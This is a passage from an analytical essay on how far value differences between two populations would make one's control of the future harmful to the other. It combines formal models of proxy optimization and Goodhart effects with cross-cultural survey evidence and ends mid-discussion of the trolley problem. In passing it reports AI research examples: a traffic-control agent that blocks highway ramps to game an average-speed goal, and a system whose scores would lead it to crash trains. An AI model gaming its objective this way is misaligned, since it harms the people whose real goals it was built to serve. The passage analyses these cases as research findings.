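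### Wanting whatever turns out to be good

Moral agreement would change what people do only if they cared about being right. Suppose Emma defends free speech and believes this is the best thing she can do. If she wants to do whatever is best, which philosophers call *de dicto* motivation, she will change course when she learns that something else would be better. If she is attached to free speech itself, which they call *de re* motivation, she will keep defending it anyway. A convincing moral discovery could therefore bring the two populations together if most people in both had *de dicto* motivation, but it might change nothing if A is attached to liberty itself and B to harmony.

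MacAskill and Moorhouse think most people today are closer to the attached Emma. People like certain things, want more of them, and rarely act as though they might be profoundly ignorant about morality. Superintelligent AI could let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years, but it couldn't make anyone want to follow the results. Many people might tell their AI advisers to take a religion or the special importance of biological humans as given, much as politicians appoint advisers who share their outlook. Even someone willing to listen might not understand the argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

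This judgment is about people who have never had such advisers, and it may be too pessimistic. People sometimes give up things they like because an argument persuades them, and a population can change its policies without being unanimous. Attachment to particular things also doesn't always prevent agreement, as with parents in both populations who want their children to be happy.

Convergence could also come too late. If A and B would agree after 10,000 years of thought, but A settles the nearby galaxies in its first century of power, A will settle them according to the values it has now.

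## How lost value depends on the size and kind of difference

Populations A and B will probably have different values. Suppose they differ by ten percentage points in the weight they give to something. A member of B who has to live with A's choices could lose 2% of the attainable value or all of it. The loss depends on whether B can do without that thing, and on how A and B judge futures that nobody has yet seen.

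### A limit on the harm from small differences

Suppose A and B each score every possible future from 0 to 1, and their scores for the same future never differ by more than some small number ε. Write A(x) and B(x) for the two scores of a future x. Let a be A's favourite future and b be B's. Then:

1. B(a) ≥ A(a) − ε, because the two scores for a differ by at most ε.
2. A(a) ≥ A(b), because a is A's favourite.
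3. A(b) ≥ B(b) − ε, because the two scores for b also differ by at most ε.
4. Together these give B(a) ≥ B(b) − 2ε.

If A's and B's scores for a future never differ by more than ε, B loses at most 2ε when A chooses. For example, if the scores never differ by more than 0.02, B loses at most 4 percentage points. This limit holds however powerful A is and however many futures it can choose from, so strong optimization alone can't make value fragile. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) proves a related result for the numerical goals that AI systems learn to pursue. When a system pursues one goal and the result is scored by another, the loss has an upper limit that shrinks to zero as the distance between the goals does.

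The assumption that the scores stay close for *every* possible future is demanding, because A and B have experience of very few of them. Value is fragile only if A and B disagree slightly about familiar cases but greatly about some unfamiliar case that A would choose.

This does happen with AI systems. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulation in which a program controls a few of the cars. The real aim was to reduce everyone's commuting time, but the program's goal was to raise average speed. In ordinary traffic, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But the program learned to block the ramps onto the highway, so that cars already there moved freely while the others waited indefinitely. It did about 25 times worse on the real aim than a program that drove much as people do. The paper concludes that a fixed limit on the disagreement,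 like ε, is unrealistic in many such cases.

They also prove a guarantee for an agent that stays close to familiar behaviour. Let ρ be the correlation between A's and B's scores in familiar situations, and let g_A and g_B be the gains by each population's standards, in standard deviations. If D measures how far A departs from familiar behaviour, then

g_B ≥ (g_A − √((1 − ρ²) × D)) / ρ

D is 0 if nothing changes, 9 if A keeps only a tenth of the familiar situations, and 99 if it keeps only a hundredth. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and the scores follow bell curves. If A keeps the tenth it likes best, A gains 1.75 standard deviations and B gains at least 0.5. If A keeps only the hundredth it likes best, A gains 2.67, but the theorem no longer guarantees B any gain. The theorem does not cover a world full of situations that never occurred before, though B might still like that world.

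### Two goods with diminishing returns

Suppose A has to divide a fixed stock of resources between two goods, such as art and exploration. Let x₁ and x₂ be the shares they receive, and let B's value be

w₁ ln(x₁) + w₂ ln(x₂)

where the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. With logarithmic values like these, a population does best to spend in proportion to its weights. If B weights the goods 50/50 and A weights them 60/40, A's choice costs B

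0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.020

B would be equally happy with 98% of the resources, split 50/50, so having A in charge is as bad for B as losing 2% of all resources. This is also a 2% loss of value if B thinks doubling both goods would be twice as good. If B's values are satiable, the loss of value may be much smaller.

| A's split | B's loss, as a share of resources |
|---|---|
| 55/45 | 0.5% |
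| 60/40 | 2% |
| 70/30 | 8% |
| 90/10 | 40% |
| 100/0 | 100% |

Small gaps cause little loss because, near B's ideal split, the last bit of spending on each good is worth about the same to B, so moving a little from one good to the other hardly matters. Doubling a small gap roughly quadruples the loss.

The standardized difference (d) doesn't determine any of these losses. Someone in B with average views loses 2% from a ten-point gap, whether d is 0.5 because individuals vary a lot or 2 because they vary little. Someone in B who would prefer 70/30 is better off under A, because they lose 2% if A's average prevails and about 8% if B's does.

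### Three goods that are all needed

Now add a third good that B can't do without. It might be whatever it takes to make sure that artificial minds are conscious. Let B's value be

V = x₁^0.45 × x₂^0.45 × x₃^0.10

Taking logarithms gives the same formula as before, with a third good and weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Because the terms are multiplied together, the total is zero if any term is zero, as in Forethought's product model.

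If A gives the third good no weight, it spends nothing on it and B loses everything. If A gives it a weight of 0.01 and splits the rest equally, B keeps

(0.495^0.9 × 0.01^0.1) / (0.45^0.9 × 0.10^0.1) = 0.87

of the attainable value, a loss of about 13%.

| Share A gives the third good | B's lost value |
|---|---|
| 10% (B's ideal) | 0% |
| 5% | 2% |
| 1% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 31% |
| One part in a million | 65% |
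| Nothing | 100% |

In a survey that asked people to divide 100 points among the three goods, B would give the third good 10 points and A would give it either 1 or 0. Most researchers would treat gaps of 9 and 10 points as practically the same, but here the extra point accounts for 87% of the attainable value. B lost only 2% from a ten-point gap between two goods that both populations valued.

The result depends on the assumption that B gets nothing of value without the third good. Suppose instead that B's value is 0.45√x₁ + 0.45√x₂ + 0.10√x₃. Each good still has diminishing returns, but more of one can make up for the lack of another. If A ignores the third good and splits everything equally between the other two, B now loses only 1.2%. So the loss from A ignoring something depends on whether B regards it as essential or merely nice to have. People's rankings of their priorities don't show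 this, because someone might rank clean air below their career and still be unable to live without it.

### When A ignores something B values

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result about omissions. In their model a person relies on a robot whose goal mentions only some of the things the person cares about. With A as the robot and B as the person, they assume that:

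- B cares about several attributes of the world, and always prefers more of each.
- A's goal also rises with each attribute it counts, but it ignores at least one of those that B cares about.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so A can eventually raise one only by lowering another.
- Pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad for B. In mathematical terms, the set of feasible worlds that B scores at u or higher is compact, whatever u is.
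- At least one ignored attribute can fall very low before it reaches its minimum.

Under these assumptions, A's efforts eventually push the world's value to B below any given level u, provided the ignored attribute can fall far enough. Of all the feasible worlds that B scores at u or higher, one is A's favorite. Even there, A could gain by lowering the ignored attribute a little and using the freed resources for something it counts. A's best option must therefore be a world that B scores below u.

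Diminishing returns protected B in the model with two goods, but here they can make B worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns help to satisfy the fourth assumption. As A keeps moving resources away from the ignored attribute, each further gain in the other attributes is worth less to B, while each further sacrifice harms B at least as much as the last.

The value lost by ignoring an attribute depends on how far that attribute can fall. In one of the paper's examples, the designers of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, with each at 5. If the site is optimized only for revenue and engagement, each of those rises to about 7.1. If the other two can't fall below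 zero, the total is 14.1, a loss of 29%. The loss could be far greater if well-being could become strongly negative and lowering it raised revenue or engagement.

The same applies to animals if A gives no weight to their welfare. At one extreme, A might have no use for animals and create none, so B loses only the good animal lives there could have been. At the other, A might farm trillions of them as cheaply as possible. Surveys of A would show the same indifference to animals in both cases.

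Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe ways to avoid the loss. If the robot's goal matches the person's on everything it mentions, and the robot leaves everything else unchanged, any gain for the robot is also a gain for the person. Alternatively, the person can revise the goal at regular intervals, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world too quickly. B might protect itself from A in similar ways, by having A promise to leave certain things alone or give B regular chances to object. But the paper leaves the question of how to combine many people's preferences to future work.

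The theorem covers only goals that ignore something completely. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report Neth's objection that simplified goals which count every attribute deserve study too, and they find a condition under which such goals can also be catastrophic. Giving some weight to everything B values is therefore not always enough to make A safe for B. It was enough to prevent a total loss in the model with three goods, but there A and B agreed about what each good was and how the goods combined.

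### Choosing the best of many options

A third model drops that agreement and has A and B each score a long list of possible futures. Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves centred on zero with the same spread, and the correlation between them is ρ. If A gives its favourite future a score of m, B's expected score for that future is ρ × m, while B would give its own favourite about m. B therefore receives the fraction ρ of the possible gain, however many futures A searches. In the earlier example of a million futures, that fraction is nine-tenths.

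This reassuring result depends on the bell curve. A's score for an option is V + X, where V is B's score and X is the "error", meaning whatever A sees in the option that B doesn't. An error of ten standard deviations practically never occurs in a bell curve. Heavy-tailed distributions, such as those of wealth and financial returns, produce extreme values much more often, though still rarely.

Suppose V still follows a bell curve and the correlation is still 0.9, but the chance of an error larger than x falls only in proportion to 1/x³. Among a million options, the largest error will typically be more than 50 times the standard deviation of B's scores. A will almost always choose an option with an enormous error, and B's score for that option will be largely a matter of luck. On average, it will be about 0.06 standard deviations above the score of a random option, while B's favourite would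 be 4.9 above. B gets about 1% of the possible gain, compared with 90% when the errors also follow a bell curve. If A searches a billion options, B gets about 0.1%.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results for cases where the error is independent of the true value:

- **Heavy-tailed error:** if the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, then the harder A selects, the closer B's expected value falls to that of a random option.
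- **Light-tailed error:** if the error's tail is thinner than that of any exponential curve, and the true value has no upper limit, then B's expected value rises without limit as A selects harder.

"Catastrophic" here means that A's search leaves B no better off than a random option would. If a random option is a cloud of dust and B already has a decent life, the result is also catastrophic in the ordinary sense.

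Whether heavy tails hurt B depends partly on whether B's own values have them too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied cases where both the true value and the error follow power laws, a common type of heavy-tailed distribution. If the true value has the heavier tail, the correlation among A's top choices approaches 1, so A's favourites are excellent for B. That correlation becomes negative if the error has the heavier tail. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises such results as a progression in which optimization goes from useful to useless to harmful as the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's.

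Forethought expects the best uses of resources to be far better than almost all others, which means that value has a heavy tail. If A and B agree about what makes those uses so good, A will find them and B will benefit enormously. If they see extraordinary value in different uses, the error, meaning the difference between their valuations, also has a heavy tail.

A measure that correlates highly with the true goal can still be a poor guide to the best options. For some heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that a correlation of 0.9 justifies selecting no more narrowly than the top half of the options. Selecting only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. They also simulated a website that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever they have already seen. The designers' measure underestimated this shift, but its correlation with the user's actual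 satisfaction was still 0.8. Of 100,000 versions of the program, the one that did best on the measure scored 986 for actual satisfaction, while the highest actual satisfaction of any version was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard this simple simulation as compelling evidence that such failures are common in practice.

### Where the disagreements lie

Kwa and colleagues assume in their theorems that errors are equally likely to affect good and bad options. They acknowledge that this is probably false for AI systems, and give an example of how much it matters. In that example, applied to A and B, the two populations agree exactly about very good and very bad futures and disagree only about middling ones. If those disagreements are large enough, A's highest scores will go to middling futures that it overrates. B then ends up with a mediocre future, even though A's errors are not heavy-tailed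 and average zero at every level of value.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence and finds a more comforting result for bell curves. As long as B's scores vary more than the errors do, harder selection by A keeps improving the outcome for B without limit, even though the correlation between their scores *among the top options* shrinks to zero. Similarly, choosing tall people is a good way to find professional basketball players, although height may be only weakly related to skill among those players.

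This weakens an inference in the argument from extremal Goodhart. Even if A and B disagree about how to rank the top few options, those options may all be superb by B's standards, so the disagreement doesn't show that A's favourite is worth no more to B than a random arrangement of matter. The argument for fragility requires either that the correlation disappear across the whole range of options or that the errors have heavy tails.

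Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example in which selection drives the true value down to its minimum, because the errors are heavy-tailed and the largest ones tend to occur where the true value is low. If A's and B's values differed in this way, the things A finds most wonderful would often be ones that B finds worthless.

A single disagreement about one outcome can be ruinous. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction where an automated system controls two switches. People give a score of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to making only one turn, depending on which train it is, and 0 to making both turn, which makes them crash. The system's scores are the same except that it gives the crash a 1. If it is powerful enough to get what it most prefers, it will cause the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that when people regard no state of the world as perfect, one disagreement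 is always enough to make such a result possible.

If the system's score for one randomly chosen state were replaced by a random number between 0 and 1, it would prefer the crash only 2.5% of the time. A bad outcome becomes much more likely as the number of states grows. Suppose there are a million states, A and B give the same scores to all but a thousand of them, and the highest shared score is 0.9. If A's scores for the other thousand are random numbers between 0 and 1, A's favourite will almost certainly be one of that thousand. B would then end up with a state that is, by B's scores, a random pick from those thousand, even though A and B agree about 99.9% of all states. But if A scored none of those thousand above 0.9, the disagreement would do no harm.

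B is also safer if it is easy to please. Cross and colleagues show that if B regards 200 of 1,000 states as perfect, A must disagree with B about at least 201 states before A is certain to choose the worst one, because A has to rate all 200 perfect states lower and the worst state higher. This helps to explain why satiable values are less fragile.

### From AI goals to human populations

Most of these results come from research on AI systems whose goals only approximate what their designers want. The proofs apply equally to a population or ruler that pursues one goal as hard as it can, but some of their assumptions fit human populations less well.

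Designers often leave things out because they can't measure them, as with the well-being of an online community. Populations don't get their values from a designer's list, and they rarely lack a value entirely, at least for familiar things. A value is more likely to be missing where people have not yet formed a view, as with the treatment of digital minds.

A and B also start with a great deal of shared information. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an AI with a fixed goal about outcomes, in settings where pursuing an arbitrary goal with great skill ruins nearly everything but acting at random is harmless. They show that a sufficiently capable AI then causes a catastrophe unless its goal contains an impractically large amount of information about what its designers really want. A wouldn't have to learn B's values from scratch,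 because both populations are human and can read each other's books. A's values may already contain most of the information that matters to B, but nobody knows how much of it would help A predict what B would want done with a galaxy.

Marklund and colleagues also find that limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable results. For populations, this supports the view that the danger comes from combining different values with very great power, but it doesn't show how much power would be too much.

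No one knows whether the differences between populations have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, programs that score a chatbot's answers, and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. This suggests the errors were light-tailed too, but it isn't evidence about how A's view of the best futures differs from B's. Few people have scored a large number of possible futures, and a test would have to include the very strange ones, since a heavy tail shows up only in extreme cases.

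### What average scores leave out

Surveys usually report the average weight a population gives to something. In the models, that average can matter much less than whether anyone with power gives the thing no weight at all, and how people's views extend to cases they have never encountered.

Two populations can have the same average values and still be very different to live under. In the three-goods example, B gives the third good a weight of 10%. Suppose everyone in one version of A gives it 1%, while in another version one person in ten gives it 10% and the rest give it nothing. The average is 1% in both, so a comparison of averages would treat them as equally distant from B. But if a randomly chosen member of A rules everything, B is certain to lose about 13% in the first version, while in the second B has a 90% chance of losing everything and a 10% chance of losing nothing.

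To distinguish low weight from no weight, researchers would have to report how many people give something no weight, as well as the mean. Even then, the lowest answer on a scale from 1 to 10 could mean either "a little" or "not at all". It might be more useful to ask people whether they would accept a future with none of the thing but much more of everything else. Someone might rank freedom seventh out of ten but refuse to give up the last of it for any amount of comfort, and the ranking alone wouldn't show that.

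It is harder to find out how people's views extend to unfamiliar cases. Two people who give animal welfare the same rating may disagree completely about whether to replace wild animals with contented artificial ones. Researchers could ask about such cases, but many people would never have considered them before and might answer differently a week later.

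## What surveys show about differences between and within countries

People in most of the world rate being honest and helpful to those close to them well above being rich or powerful. Schwartz and Bardi (2001) reported this agreement in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, after years in which psychologists, themselves included, had looked almost entirely for differences. In the formal models, the harm population B suffers under population A depends on how much their values differ and on whether A gives no weight to something B can't do without. Surveys provide a good deal of evidence about the first factor but much less about the second.

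### A ranking that most countries share

The psychologists Schwartz and Bardi used a questionnaire that lists 56 or 57 values, such as equality, loyalty and wealth. Respondents rated each one as a guiding principle in their own lives, from −1 (opposed to my principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). Schwartz and Bardi then averaged the ratings of related values to get scores for ten broad types of value.

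The main evidence for a common ranking of values came from 13 samples that were roughly representative of a country or part of one. Benevolence, which covers helpfulness, honesty and loyalty towards people one is close to, came first. Self-direction (thinking and acting independently) and universalism (concern for everyone, including strangers) tied for second, followed by security, conformity, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, tradition and power. About 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations and 19,000 students in 54 produced nearly the same order. In 83% of the samples, the scores correlated at least 0.80 with the common ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement.

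The clearest exception was in Africa, where Black teachers and students rated conformity above all other values and gave unusually little importance to self-direction. Of the 13 samples, the Chinese one consisted of Shanghai factory workers, and none was American. Among teachers and students, North Americans matched the common ranking closely (average correlations of 0.95 and 0.93) and East Asians a little less closely (0.89 and 0.86).

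Two countries can each correlate highly with the world average and still differ from each other. If each correlates 0.80 with the average but they depart from it in opposite directions, their correlation with each other could be as low as 0.28. At 0.92, the typical figure for the 13 samples, it could be no lower than 0.69. Two groups can also rank values in the same order but hold them with different strength. The average scores of teachers and students correlated at 0.93, yet the two groups differed significantly on eight of the ten types of value.

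Schwartz and Bardi explain the ranking by what groups need to survive. They think cooperation among people who live closely together matters most, then willingness to work and solve problems, then some freedom for people to do as they like. If they are right, some of the agreement may depend on conditions that a very rich future would remove. Parents would still need to be kind to their children, but a society that no longer relied on anyone's labour would have less reason to teach people to be productive. Schwartz and Bardi also suggest that concern for strangers is useful mainly where people have to deal with them, and that it may threaten a group's solidarity during conflict. If A controlled the future, B would depend on this concern for strangers.

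### How much of the variation lies between countries

In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) asked how far people in the same country share values that set them apart from people elsewhere. They used three datasets that measured values in different ways and covered about 169,000 people in total: students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and representative samples from 62 countries worldwide. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries and rejected the strong claim that culture determines values. Values related to autonomy, relationships and competence were important nearly everywhere. Only conformity appeared to be both shared within countries and different between them.

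Differences between countries were small compared with those between individuals in the same country. *Examining Variability in Values Attributed to Culture* covered 144,857 workers from 31 language groups and found that language group accounted for between 7% and 17% of the variation in their answers, depending on the value. The study also measured personality for comparison, since few people think that culture determines whether someone is outgoing. Language group accounted for 3% to 12% of the variation in personality.

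Countries differ much more on some topics than on others. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?”*, examined 243 questions from the World Values Survey, which interviews representative samples of people in each participating country. Across 59 countries, nationality accounted for 9% of the variation in views about science and technology, 26% for religion and 31% for sexuality. People everywhere said that family was important. Even on religion and sexuality, most of the variation was within countries.

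These shares can be converted into standardized differences. If a share s of the variation lies between countries, and both national averages and individual answers follow bell curves, two randomly chosen countries differ on average by 1.13 × √(s/(1 − s)) within-country standard deviations. The expected squared difference between two people from different countries is 1/(1 − s) times that between two people from the same country.

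| Topic | Share between groups | Typical gap (d) | Extra squared difference between people from different groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values, lowest share among language groups | 7% | 0.31 | 8% |
| Science and technology | 9% | 0.35 | 10% |
| Values, highest share among language groups | 17% | 0.51 | 20% |
| Religion | 26% | 0.67 | 35% |
| Sexuality | 31% | 0.76 | 45% |

The half standard deviation between A and B is therefore realistic for a broad value, though towards the high end, but it is smaller than the typical difference on a question about religion or sex.

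The figures probably understate the real gaps somewhat, because people misread questions, guess, or answer differently from one week to the next, and all of this counts as variation within a country. If half the variance within A and B were noise of this kind, a measured d of 0.5 would correspond to a true gap of about 0.71.

*Human values and value instantiations* (Hanel, 2016) compared groups by how much their answers overlapped. It used 22 measures of values, trust and moral attitudes from 86,272 people in 60 countries, grouped by nationality, age, sex, income, education and religion. On average, the answers of two groups overlapped by more than 90%, which corresponds to a Cohen's d of less than about 0.25. This average includes comparisons between men and women or old and young, so it doesn't show how far apart any two countries are.

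Hanel also asked whether people who agree on abstract words like "freedom" have different things in mind. People in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom gave concrete examples of 23 values, and their answers again varied more within countries than between them. One difference was that people in the UK tended to connect creativity with art rather than science and Brazilians didn't, though this may have depended on how the questions presented art and science.

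Those examples came from ordinary life, so they offer only some reassurance. Small differences in outlook might have larger consequences for someone designing a whole world. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* (2025) reanalyses two large studies, covering 61 countries, of how satisfied people would ideally like to be with their lives. Societies whose members want as much happiness as possible tend to be Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD). If A held that ideal and B didn't, the difference might matter little until someone could keep people in permanent bliss.

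### How small gaps add up

Suppose A and B differ by half a standard deviation on each of many questions, and a person's answer to one question doesn't help predict their answers to the others. The combined gap grows with the square root of the number of questions, so it is 1 standard deviation for four questions and 5 standard deviations for a hundred.

| Number of questions | Combined gap | Overlap | Correct guesses of a person's population |
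|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 80% | 60% |
| 4 | 1 | 62% | 69% |
| 16 | 2 | 32% | 84% |
| 100 | 5 | 1% | 99% |

Two populations can thus overlap almost completely on each question and still be almost perfectly distinguishable when all the answers are combined. Real answers are correlated, so each added question usually helps less in telling the populations apart. If every pair of answers had a correlation of 0.2 and the gaps all ran in the same direction, at most about 71% of guesses about which population a person belongs to would be correct, however many questions were asked.

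But two populations can be easy to tell apart even if their members' values don't differ much more between populations than within them. In the example with a hundred unrelated questions, the typical distance between two members of A, measured across all their answers, is 14.1 standard deviations. Between a member of A and a member of B it is 15.0, only 6% more, the same increase as with one question. If you belong to A, a random member of B would be closer to you than a random compatriot about a quarter of the time, even though the guesses are 99% accurate.

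Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, measured the overall distance between countries with a statistic that biologists use to compare the genes of two populations. They treated each question in the World Values Survey as a gene and each answer as a variant of it. The formula is

distance = (H_T − H_G) / H_T

where H_T is the average number of differences between two people drawn from both populations combined, and H_G is the average between two people from the same population. It is 0 if the populations answer identically, and 1 if everyone in one gives one answer and everyone in the other gives another.

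The distance between China and the United States was 0.150. Canada was much closer to the United States, at 0.026, and Egypt was the furthest from it, at 0.234. Vietnam was the closest country to China, at 0.057. Muthukrishna and colleagues also compared regions within countries and found that the average distance between regions was 0.01 in the United States, 0.05 in China and 0.11 in India. By this measure, Americans from different regions are very similar, and the distance between China and the United States is larger than the average distance between two Indian regions.

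A distance of 0.150 is what we would get on a yes-or-no question if 69.4% of one population and 30.6% of the other said yes. Two people from the same population would disagree on that question 42.5% of the time, and two people from different populations 57.5% of the time. The difference between the populations is substantial, about as large as the one for religion in the earlier table, but people within each population still disagree very often. The 0.150 is an average over many questions, some of which concern habits, such as attending religious services, rather than values.

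Populations also differ in how readily they choose extreme answers, so Muthukrishna and colleagues merged pairs of answers such as "very important" and "rather important". Fischer and Schwartz concluded that such answering habits didn't explain the consensus they found.

### Countries have moved further apart

The World Values Survey included the same 40 questions about values in all seven of its rounds between 1981 and 2022. Among the 76 countries that took part at least twice, national averages moved apart on 27 of the 40. The biggest changes concerned tolerance and personal freedom. The spread of national averages rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 61% on whether euthanasia is. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% in the country's first round to 18% in its most recent, while the share of Pakistanis rose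 from 32% to 49%.

Countries' values did not converge as the countries grew richer. Income per head roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, and people in both became more accepting of homosexuality, but acceptance rose faster in Canada and the gap widened by half. Neighbouring countries did become more alike, and most of the worldwide divergence had happened by the fifth survey round and has slowed since. This is evidence against expecting values to converge by themselves. It doesn't refute the idea that careful reflection would lead to convergence, because forty years of trade, television and migration are a poor substitute for such reflection.

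Disagreement within countries rose in some places and fell in others, with no general trend. When national averages move apart and the spread within each country stays the same, the standardized difference grows. If the gap between A and B doubled from half a standard deviation to one, the expected squared difference between a member of A and a member of B would be 50% larger than between two compatriots, instead of 12.5% larger. Halving the spread of opinion within each population, with the gap unchanged, would have the same effect on this percentage. Countries whose citizens agree with each other tend to have more unusual values. Sweden and Norway, for instance, have reached a fairly wide consensus that divorce and abortion are acceptable.

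### Rule by a compatriot and rule by a foreigner

The figure of 12.5% comes from comparing expected squared differences between people's answers. Measuring answers in standard deviations makes the variance within each population 1. The expected squared difference between two random members of A is the sum of their variances, 1 + 1 = 2. For a member of A and a member of B, it also includes the squared gap between the averages, which makes it 2 + 0.5² = 2.25, or 12.5% more. A random compatriot's answer is closer to yours than a random foreigner's is only 52% of the time.

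Squared differences are the relevant measure if losses behave as they did in the model with two goods, where doubling a small gap roughly quadrupled the loss. Suppose you live in A and would lose 9% of the attainable value, on average, if a random member of B shaped the future. You would then lose 8% if a random member of A did, so eight-ninths of the loss comes from someone else shaping the future and only the remaining ninth from that person being foreign.

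Nationality would still matter little even if value were fragile, for example if a future were perfectly good to you when the ruler's answer was within some threshold of yours and worthless otherwise.

| Threshold, in standard deviations | Chance of ruin under a random compatriot | Chance of ruin under a random foreigner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94% | 95% |
| 1 | 48% | 51% |
| 3 | 3.4% | 4.5% |

If a difference in values of a tenth of a standard deviation is enough to ruin the future, nearly all your compatriots would ruin it too. Someone could accept that and fear everybody, an outlook Carlsmith describes without endorsing. But they can't easily use a gap of half a standard deviation to argue that B would be a catastrophe and A would be fine. In the last row, where only very large differences matter, foreign rule is about a third more likely than domestic rule to end in ruin, but both risks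 are small.

The comparison assumes that the two populations have the same spread and differ only moderately. It would fail for a value held by nearly everyone in A and hardly anyone in B. Such values are uncommon, at least among those that surveys measure.

### Whether institutions carry a country's values

The other assumption is that a random individual rules. Parliaments, courts, schools and religious bodies usually have more influence than any one citizen. If each population were governed by its average view, a random member of A would face an expected squared difference of 1 under A's government and 1.25 under B's. The penalty for foreign rule would double from 12.5% to 25%, because a government that follows the average avoids the added risk that a ruler's values are far from that average.

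Schwartz, whose surveys supply much of the evidence for similarity, has since argued that a society's culture exists largely outside its members' heads, in the expectations and pressures they meet at school, at work and in public life. He treats the average of their personal values as only an indirect sign of that culture. On this view, a country could have a distinctive culture even if its citizens disagreed about nearly everything. Schwartz and Bardi had already warned that comparing average individuals isn't the right way to compare cultures.

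Some evidence suggests that a country's prevailing values matter in addition to a person's own. *What Kinds of Value Motives* notes earlier research showing that a country's average personal values predict individuals' moral attitudes. *Cultural and personal values interact to predict divorce* (2025) found that divorce was more common and more accepted in nations that emphasise autonomy and among individuals who value independence and pleasure. Personal values also had more influence in those nations. Two people with the same personal values might therefore behave differently because one lives where people are freer to act on them.

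Institutions could also exaggerate a gap. Suppose each population's official norm lies a quarter of a standard deviation beyond its average, away from the other population. The expected squared difference between a random member of A and the norm is then about 1.06 for A's norm and 1.56 for B's, or 47% more. Norms could instead bring populations closer, as when two countries that differ in religion adopt similar constitutions.

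So the argument from compatriots is strong against anyone who fears B because of its people's survey answers, but weaker against someone who fears its laws and ruling party. The second fear needs different evidence, and it also depends on whether B's institutions would last for thousands of years after the conditions that produced them had gone, which surveys that began in 1981 can't show.

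## Evidence on what reflection does to moral disagreement

Most people who answer a values survey spend only a few seconds on each question. Researchers can't observe what Americans or Chinese people would value after unlimited reflection, but they can study people who tend to think carefully, people who do so for a living, and people who have just heard an argument. If reflection leads to convergence, populations should differ less among their more reflective members, and good arguments should move people with different starting views towards the same answer. Otherwise, differences should persist or grow with careful thought, and people's conclusions should still depend on their starting views.

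### Intuitions in different cultures

In the early 2000s some philosophers began to test their thought experiments on the public, and a few early results suggested that East Asians and Westerners had very different intuitions. Knobe (2021) reviewed two decades of this research in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* and concluded that the differences are mostly small. He had expected the opposite and says he has no idea how to explain the result.

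One of his examples comes from a study of 5,268 people in 21 places. The researchers asked some of them whether anyone could have free will in a universe where earlier events determine everything that happens. Knobe reanalysed the answers and found that 47% said yes and 53% said no. People disagreed within each region of the world, and the proportions did not differ significantly between regions.

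Another example concerns names. Suppose everyone believes that Gödel proved a famous theorem, but he stole the proof from a man called Schmidt. Researchers asked participants whether someone who knows nothing else about Gödel means the thief or the true author when using his name. In the original study, a strong majority of Asian participants chose the true author, while Westerners were divided. Knobe pooled the later research, including studies with other stories, and found that 56% of Western answers and 45% of Asian ones fitted the theory on which the name means the thief. At those rates, two randomly chosen Westerners would disagree 49% of the time, and a Westerner and an Asian 51%.

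Stich and Machery (2021), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, accuse Knobe of cherry-picking. He had cited 30 studies with 12,696 participants in an earlier paper, and they reply with a list of 100 studies that did find differences between groups. Those studies had over 40 million participants, all but about 93,000 of them in the three largest. The list covers differences in personality and thinking style as well as culture, and it doesn't give the size of the differences. A large study can detect a real difference between two groups whose answers overlap almost completely, so both sides could be right about their own studies.

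In his rejoinder, *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, Knobe accepts that the differences are real but argues that many of them hide a shared pattern. Americans tend to say that someone who knowingly causes a side effect did so intentionally if it is harmful but not if it is helpful. Some Pacific islanders did not seem to share this pattern when the person in the story was a High Chief. When researchers in Samoa and Vanuatu changed the chief to a commoner, participants were much less likely to call the helpful side effect intentional. The two cultures apparently had similar ideas about intention but different attitudes to chiefs. That still leaves a difference in values, because populations differ in how much they value deference to authority.

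Knobe also suggests that moral views may vary more than the intuitions he reviewed. Parents teach their children about right and wrong, but hardly ever about what the name "Gödel" refers to. His evidence of stability therefore applies less to views on liberty or animal welfare than to intuitions about free will.

### American and Chinese answers to the trolley problem

The best-studied moral case is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless you act. In the Switch version, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, but the body of the one person on it would stop the trolley. In Footbridge, you can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path.

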